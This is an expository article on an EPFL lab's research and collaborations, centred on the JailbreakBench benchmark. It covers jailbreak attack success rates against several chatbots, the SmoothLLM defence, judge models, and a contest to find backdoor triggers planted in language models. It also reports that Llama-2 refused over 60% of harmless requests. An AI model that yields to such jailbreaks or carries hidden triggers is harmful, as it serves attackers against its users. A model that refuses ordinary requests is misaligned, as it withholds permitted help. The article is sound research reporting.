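Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the permitted changes are unrealistically large, which makes them easy to spot. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary network on every image, but a simple detector based on image frequencies caught all of the altered ones. The same detector missed about 43% of the images from an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network.

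This is a fair point about deployed systems, which can reject strange inputs, but none of the attacks in the comparison was designed to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about it would adapt. Croce and colleagues also acknowledge that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, since attackers may not keep to small changes in pixel values.

Researchers still rely on AutoAttack and RobustBench. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses nine RobustBench models to test an attack that changes only a few pixels.

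### Croce's later work with Hein

Croce and Hein moved on to models that combine images and text. Aalto University's page *Francesco Croce* lists two of their papers on CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with a picture's numbers close to those of its caption. Many chatbots use the image half of CLIP to process pictures, so an attack on CLIP can also work against the chatbot.

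In *Robust CLIP* (2024), written with Christian Schlarmann and Naman Deep Singh, they retrained the image half with a form of adversarial training. For each picture x, they search for the small change δ that moves the output furthest from the original CLIP's output for the unaltered picture, then adjust the weights to reduce that distance, ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², where φ₀ is the original image half and φ the new one. This needs no labels. The outputs for ordinary pictures stay close to the old ones, so developers can put the new half into an existing chatbot without retraining the rest.

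The same four researchers then used robust CLIP models to measure how similar two images look to people (2025). Croce, Singh and Hein also worked on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) from CLIP.

### Zhao and the longest answers

In Lausanne, Croce and Andriushchenko also worked with Hao Zhao on a question largely unrelated to attacks. Zhao did his master's thesis in the lab under Flammarion, and Croce's CV lists him among the students Croce supervised.

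By 2024 researchers broadly agreed that instruction fine-tuning needs good examples more than it needs many, but they disagreed about how to find good ones. LIMA used examples chosen by hand, while AlpaGasus used GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality scores to select them. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used a much cruder method. They kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, on the theory that long responses contain more to learn and are harder to overfit.

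Models trained on these examples consistently beat models trained on the LIMA and AlpaGasus selections. The judges were other language models, which tend to prefer long answers, but Zhao and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that length alone didn't explain the gain. They recommended the longest responses as the default baseline for any work on instruction fine-tuning.

Sorting by length is a useful baseline, because a more complex selection method that can't beat it is of little use. In a 2025 follow-up, the same four researchers asked whether putting examples in the prompt could replace training. This worked to some extent, but not as well as fine-tuning.

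Zhao received his master's degree in March 2024 and stayed on as a research assistant. On his home page, *Hao Zhao (赵皓)*, he describes himself as an incoming PhD student at EPFL for autumn 2025. He isn't among the five PhD students EPFL lists for Flammarion, so if he started as planned, he is probably in another group there. His name is common, but the code for both fine-tuning papers is on his GitHub profile, which helps identify him.

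### Finland, and a second group in Tübingen

Croce started as an assistant professor at Aalto University in October 2025, alongside his post at the ELLIS Institute Finland. In Aalto University's *The research puzzle of when humans and AI don’t see eye to*, he said he wants to extend his work on benchmarks to generative AI. According to his CV, he helped write the applications for two grants that support the EPFL lab's safety research: $100,000 from Google for the content moderation project and $200,000 from Schmidt Sciences for the project on judging agents.

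Andriushchenko returned to Tübingen and started his own group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in September 2025, separate from Hein's group at the university. Both men have ties to the Tübingen AI Center, so the two groups are easy to confuse. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists Jeremy Qin, Ben Rank, Jeanne Salle and David Schmotz as PhD students in Andriushchenko's group.

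The research subject has changed too. In a talk that September, Andriushchenko (2025), in *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, said that his PhD was on robustness and generalisation, that he had spent the previous two years on the safety of language models, and that his new subject was the science of AI safety. His thesis had won an ELLIS award and EPFL's prize for the best computer science thesis. According to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*, he has since led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report 2026 and helped look for weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

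Andriushchenko's priorities for students on MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, include the risks of automating AI research, ways to measure what agents can do over long tasks, and the automation of safety research, but not image classifiers (MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*).

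## What has the lab done with ETH Zurich and Penn?

In 2024 the lab worked with researchers from ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) to build JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. JailbreakBench is the only paper by all three groups. The lab has several other links with ETH Zurich, but this seems to be its only project with Penn.

### The twelve authors

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) had six authors at Penn, three at EPFL and two at ETH Zurich. The twelfth was Vikash Sehwag, who had already worked with the lab on RobustBench.

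Florian Tramèr leads ETH Zurich's Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab, which designs attacks to test how machine-learning systems behave in the worst case. He was already known for breaking published defences with adaptive attacks. His doctoral student Edoardo Debenedetti was the other ETH author.

The six Penn authors were Eric Wong, a computer scientist; Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, electrical engineers; Edgar Dobriban, a statistician; and Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, doctoral students. The same six had published PAIR, a jailbreak attack, in 2023, and four of them had written SmoothLLM, an early defence. Wong had also co-written the 2020 paper that revived one-step adversarial training, the method whose collapse Andriushchenko and Flammarion explained later that year.

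Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion brought their own attack to JailbreakBench, as well as experience running a leaderboard. The JailbreakBench website is built on RobustBench's code. Five of RobustBench's eight authors listed on dblp (Croce, Andriushchenko, Flammarion, Sehwag and Debenedetti) also worked on JailbreakBench, but Hein did not.

Debenedetti, one of the two ETH authors, had already worked with the lab during his master's at EPFL, when he joined RobustBench through a semester project. He later moved to Zurich for his doctorate. In EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS*, he called RobustBench the work he was proudest of.

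### Three problems with jailbreak research

Chao and colleagues wanted to fix three problems. Researchers had no shared standard for testing a jailbreak. They calculated costs and success rates in ways that nobody could compare. Many results were impossible to reproduce, because researchers withheld their prompts or code, or had tested commercial models that the companies kept changing.

The measured success rate of GCG, a 2023 attack by Andy Zou and colleagues, depends heavily on the test set-up. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports 98% on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. JailbreakBench reports 80% and 3% for the same attack and models. Chao and colleagues attribute the lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Both changed at once, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

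### What the benchmark contains

The core is a list of 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took the other 45 from two older collections, AdvBench and HarmBench (including the contest HarmBench grew out of). They added 100 harmless requests on similar themes, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. With no added defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama-2's apparent resistance is a tendency to refuse too much.

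Anyone who submits an attack has to state its threat model, i.e. whether the attacker can read the model's weights, can only send it prompts, or reuses prompts made for another model. The prompts can be any length. Attackers may not change the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or write the start of the model's answer, though some attackers can do both in practice.

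The benchmark also stores the exact prompts behind each reported success, so other researchers can rerun them. Its software fixes the remaining settings. For example, the model always chooses its most likely next word and stops after 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Even so, running the open models through a cloud service instead of locally changed the success rates by 1 to 3% at most.

Chao and colleagues sent their results to leading AI companies before publishing working jailbreaks. They defended the release by arguing that most of the attack code was already public, that a search engine could find most of the harmful information, and that developers could train models to resist the stored prompts. The argument about search engines was more convincing for the models of 2024 than it is for today's, which can do far more than repeat what is on the web.

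### Choosing a judge

To choose the judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' responses. Half came from Penn's attack, a quarter from GCG and a quarter from the EPFL lab's attack. Three experts labelled every response and agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as the truth. Chao and colleagues then added 100 examples from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and compared six automatic judges on all 300.

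| Judge | Agreement with the human label | Harmless answers flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama-3-70B because it did about as well as GPT-4 and its weights are public, so no company can change it between two tests. GPT-4 also sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input.

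At these error rates, an attack that actually succeeds 10% of the time would score about 67% with the keyword judge and about 20% even with Llama-3-70B.

That is probably too pessimistic for most cases, because a judge's mistakes depend on the kind of answer. Llama-3-70B found no successes for two of the attacks on Llama-2, so it seems to classify plain refusals correctly. Confused answers are harder to classify. Robey and colleagues found that a model given a scrambled prompt often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several judges in use at the time counted that reply as a jailbreak.

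Because the benchmark's judge is fixed, researchers could also tune attacks to produce answers that fool it. The rules therefore forbid attacks and defences from using this judge, and the organisers can check suspicious entries by hand.

### The results in 2024

The first comparison covered four attacks on four models. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
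|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn's attack (PAIR) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Zou and colleagues' attack (GCG) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular prompt from the web | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The EPFL lab's attack | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The popular prompt probably failed on the GPT models because OpenAI had already patched it. The EPFL attack came within a point of the top score on Vicuna and did best on the other three models. The lab's own jailbreak papers from that year likewise found that leading chatbots still answered most of the harmful requests tested.

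The EPFL attack needed 2 queries on average for Vicuna and about 1,000 for GPT-4, whereas GCG needed 256,000 for each open model. These figures remain difficult to compare because the EPFL ones leave out the queries used to prepare the attack. The benchmark helps by reporting resource use in the same units for every attack, but it didn't settle which work to include.

All four models are now several generations old, so these numbers don't measure how easy it is to jailbreak a current model.

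### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM, the Penn group's defence, relies on a weakness in some attacks. A prompt that ends in a carefully chosen string of odd characters often stops working if a few of those characters change, while an ordinary question usually survives some typos. The defence works around the model, with no retraining:

1. Make N copies of the user's prompt.
2. Randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each copy.
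3. Get the model's answer to every copy.
4. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. Take a majority vote, with a tie counting as safe.
6. Return one of the answers that agree with the vote.

Let a be the chance that a randomly altered copy no longer works as a jailbreak. With a perfect judge, the chance that the user gets a safe answer is the chance that at least half the copies are safe:

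P(safe) = Σ C(N, t)·aᵗ·(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

If a is 0.8, a single altered copy is safe 80% of the time. A vote of two fails only if both copies are jailbreaks, so it is safe 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time, and a vote of ten is safe 99.4% of the time. If a is only 0.3, a single copy is safe 30% of the time, but a vote of ten is safe only 15% of the time. SmoothLLM therefore makes the more likely outcome even more likely, and it should do badly against jailbreaks that survive typos.

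Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for a, assuming that the attack always fails once some fixed number of characters in the odd string have changed and never fails before then. They call this assumption a simplification, and the resulting guarantee depends on how accurate it is.

In their experiments, two copies with 10% of the characters replaced cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. With more than six copies, it fell below 1%. They also designed an adaptive version of GCG to attack the defence, but it did no better than the ordinary version. This result is encouraging but covers only one family of attacks.

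The defence needs N queries for every message instead of one. Robey and colleagues point out that this is tiny next to the 256,000 queries GCG needs to produce one prompt. The comparison slightly favours the defence, because the defender also runs the extra queries on every harmless message, while an attacker can reuse a prompt that works. The typos also make ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-2's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), four of the Penn researchers and others tried to reduce this loss by altering the wording while keeping the meaning.

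JailbreakBench reported weaker results for SmoothLLM. On Vicuna, the defence still cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 4%, but the rate for Penn's own attack fell only from 69% to 55%, and the rate for the popular web prompt from 90% to 73%. These smaller drops are roughly what the voting formula would predict for jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

The results for the EPFL attack conflict more directly. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM cut its success rate to near zero. In JailbreakBench, the attack still succeeded against SmoothLLM 68% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4. The two tests used different harmful requests, and JailbreakBench used Llama Guard as the judge inside the defence. If this was the version that missed 60.9% of jailbreaks in the judge comparison, many harmful answers would have entered the vote marked as safe, which may explain part of the gap.

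Other defences did better against the EPFL attack. Replacing some words with synonyms kept its success rate at 5% or less on all four models. But all of these tests reused prompts made for the undefended model. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this is possibly the simplest kind of evaluation, and that an adaptive attack might do better. Given what happened to image defences, a 5% success rate in these tests doesn't show that a defence is robust.

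### Use and upkeep since then

The benchmark was still attracting users in 2025, but it had stopped keeping up with new models. Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench*, a record of the project's public code last updated around August 2025, lists 323 downloads of the software in a month and 22 new copies of the code in a year. These figures probably understate the benchmark's use, because researchers can download the list of requests separately. Debenedetti had proposed more changes to the code than anyone else.

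JailbreakBench's last recorded change was around mid-2025, and its latest packaged release came about a year earlier. Contributors were still asked to attack Vicuna and Llama-2, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 optional. Chao and colleagues had planned to add models, update the judge and retest commercial systems periodically. This suggests that JailbreakBench had become more of a useful fixed data set than an ongoing competition.

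The list has only 100 requests, so it can show large differences in success rate, such as 4% versus 78%, but not small ones. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the gap between 69% and 71% in the results table isn't meaningful. Chao and colleagues kept the list short to make testing fast, which is reasonable given that GCG would need more than 25 million queries to cover it once.

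I would worry more about the definition of harm.

The categories follow OpenAI's usage policies of the time. Ten of the 100 requests ask for tailored legal, economic or medical advice, which many people now routinely get from chatbots, so a model that gives it may be working as intended. The public prompts also become a weaker test once developers train on them, as Chao and colleagues hoped they would, because a low success rate may then only mean that the model was trained on those prompts. Other researchers can still use the stored human labels to test a better judge, and Chao and colleagues said they would switch if one came along.

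### How deep the ties go

The lab wrote a second paper with Tramèr's group. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find hidden triggers that the Zurich researchers had planted in five language models. Croce, Andriushchenko and Flammarion entered as team "TML", came first of 12, and co-wrote the report with the organisers and two other prizewinners.

Debenedetti and Andriushchenko have also worked together without their professors. With Sehwag and others, they wrote a 2023 paper on whether more computing power is enough to make image classifiers robust. They also co-wrote a 2024 workshop paper on memorisation and copyright in language models, listed in ML Anthology's *Debenedetti, Edoardo*. Much of the lab's tie to Zurich therefore depends on two people who met through RobustBench, and Andriushchenko has since left Lausanne.

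The lab has done little with Penn beyond JailbreakBench. Hassani finished a doctorate at EPFL in 2013 and was then a postdoc at ETH Zurich, according to EPFL's *Appointment of Hamed Hassani as Assistant Professor at UPenn*. But his doctorate was in a different lab, and he had moved to Penn before Flammarion arrived in Lausanne. Hassani and Pappas published another jailbreak paper in 2025, with none of JailbreakBench's EPFL or ETH authors. OS-Harm, the lab's later benchmark for computer-using agents, has an American co-author, Zico Kolter, but nobody from Penn.

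The three groups don't appear to have shared a grant for JailbreakBench either. The Penn authors acknowledge American public funders, the Sloan Foundation and Amazon. Andriushchenko had fellowships from Google and Open Philanthropy. Debenedetti had support from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the open language model Apertus in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) doesn't list Flammarion, Andriushchenko, Croce or any of Flammarion's five current PhD students. It does list Tramèr as an adviser and Javier Rando, who led the contest report, among those who worked on the training data.

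They do list a Hao Zhao at EPFL, under post-training. This is probably the lab's former master's student, since the university and subject match, though Zhao doesn't mention Apertus on his home page. A later, indirect link is the 2026 benchmark HalluHard, which measures how often models make things up over several turns of conversation. Dongyang Fan, who worked on Apertus's pretraining, wrote it with Flammarion, Andriushchenko and Sebastien Delsad.

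The Apertus team chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance because anyone can download the weights and train the safeguards away. The team leaves that protection to whoever runs the model, who could add a filter or a wrapper like SmoothLLM. They measured how vulnerable Apertus is to jailbreaks with HarmBench rather than JailbreakBench. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 36.2% of the time against the larger Apertus model, compared with 41.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and 10.1% for Qwen2.5 72B.
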